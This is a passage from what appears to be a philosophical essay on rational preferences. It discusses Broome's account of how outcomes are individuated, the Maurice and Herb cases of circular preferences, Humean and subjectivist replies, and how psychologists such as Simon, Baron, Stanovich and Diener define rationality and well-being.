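But this solution works for anyone with circular preferences, so transitivity no longer rules anything out. Filipović imagines Herb, whose only aim in buying shares is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen. He can distinguish "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" from "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", rank the first at the top of his list and the second at the bottom, and claim to be consistent.

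Broome concludes that we have to limit which differences count, and proposes that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may draw his distinction because cowardice makes staying at home worse, but Herb may not, because the mere presence of Volkswagen on the list doesn't make Fiat shares any worse. This proposal implies that some preferences are unreasonable in themselves. A moderate Humean, who thinks rationality requires only consistency, denies that. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) quotes Broome's verdict that such a person "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean," where an extreme Humean accepts any pattern of preferences at all.

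James Dreier replies on the Humean's behalf that transitivity still constrains Maurice's preferences. Maurice ranks staying at home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to rank staying at home without cowardice above mountaineering. He can never face that choice, since he thinks it cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home, but he can imagine it. If he would rather climb even when staying at home involved no cowardice, his preferences are inconsistent. Filipović objects that Herb could pass this test too, by having equally strange preferences about imaginary choices.

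Mamou argues that decision theory applies only once the options are described in a way that includes everything the person cares about, and that choosing the description is a separate task. Filipović replies that Herb does care which shares he is comparing, so Mamou's condition does not exclude Herb either.

A Humean can take Mamou's idea further by asking what Herb cares about. If Herb wants only a higher return, whether Fiat is offered with Renault or with Volkswagen is irrelevant to his aim, because Fiat shares will earn the same either way. His preferences then conflict with that aim, and we can criticise them without calling any aim unreasonable. If the pairing matters to him for its own sake, he has a second aim, which makes him very odd but no more inconsistent than Maurice.

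This reply shows that consistency does constrain a particular person, given what he cares about. Any pattern of choices could still be consistent for someone who cared about the right things, but subjectivists already accept that people could coherently care about almost anything. Economists who define preferences by choices can't give this reply, because it depends on facts about what Herb cares about that his purchases alone don't reveal. Broome's argument is therefore more damaging to them than to subjectivists who appeal to wanting and liking.

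Broome's solution also has a difficulty. In Filipović's version of the story, Maurice would stay at home and watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, we have to know whether it makes staying at home worse. But that seems to depend on whether it is reasonable for Maurice to mind feeling silly, which Broome's principle was supposed to help us decide.

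### How psychologists define rationality

Economists sometimes defend taking wants as given on the grounds that psychologists study how wants are formed. But knowing how someone came to want something doesn't settle whether it is worth wanting, and standard definitions of rationality in psychology don't either. Herbert Simon, who worked in both fields, wrote in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983) that reason is "a gun for hire", which can serve any goal, good or bad. Jonathan Baron's textbook *Thinking and Deciding* defines rational thinking as whatever kind best helps people achieve their goals.

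Baron's definition is useful in the laboratory because an experimenter can show that people misjudge probabilities, or give up on a problem too soon, without deciding whether their aims are good. This doesn't mean that aims can't be assessed. Baron himself thinks people should search for goals as well as for ways to achieve them. Someone choosing a career, for example, might realise she had forgotten to consider whether it would help anyone.

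Keith Stanovich argues in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) that psychologists should also evaluate people's goals. He distinguishes a "thin" theory of rationality, which takes desires as given, from a "broad" one, which also assesses them. He points out that natural selection gave us some desires because they helped our ancestors' genes spread, and that these desires may now work against us, as a craving for sugar and fat often does. Drawing on Frankfurt, he also discusses people who prefer to smoke but would prefer not to have that preference, and he thinks they should try to resolve this conflict.

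Subjectivists can accept much of this. If a craving for sugar undermines someone's health, and she cares more about her health, she has reason to resist the craving whatever its origin. A smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke is criticising one of his desires on the basis of another. Subjectivists start to disagree with value-based theorists over a smoker who is fully informed, has no such wish and is content to die young, because we can't criticise him by appealing to conflicts among his desires.

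Psychologists who study well-being often let the people they study set the standard. Ed Diener and his colleagues published the Satisfaction With Life Scale in 1985. People rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agree with each of five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal." The scale doesn't specify what an ideal life contains, so a nun and a racing driver can both get the maximum score of 35.

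Diener's scale respects people's own standards, but their answers are not always stable. Infante and colleagues cite research by Schkade and Kahneman which suggests that people judging their life satisfaction give too much weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about. A low score may partly reflect a question about money on the previous page. Even a stable score would show only how someone evaluates her life. On many theories that can be good evidence of her well-being, but it doesn't measure what she has reason to do.

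Ordinary people do not always treat a person's own attitude as decisive either. In *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)* (2011), Jonathan Phillips, Luke Misenheimer and Joshua Knobe reported that people were less willing to call a woman happy if she led a shallow life of parties and celebrity than if she was a devoted mother, even when the descriptions said that she felt equally good. This is some evidence that judgements about value affect what people mean by "happy". But the participants, like those in the surveys that Jurjako cites, were not asked whether someone like Agatha has a reason to avoid her future agony.
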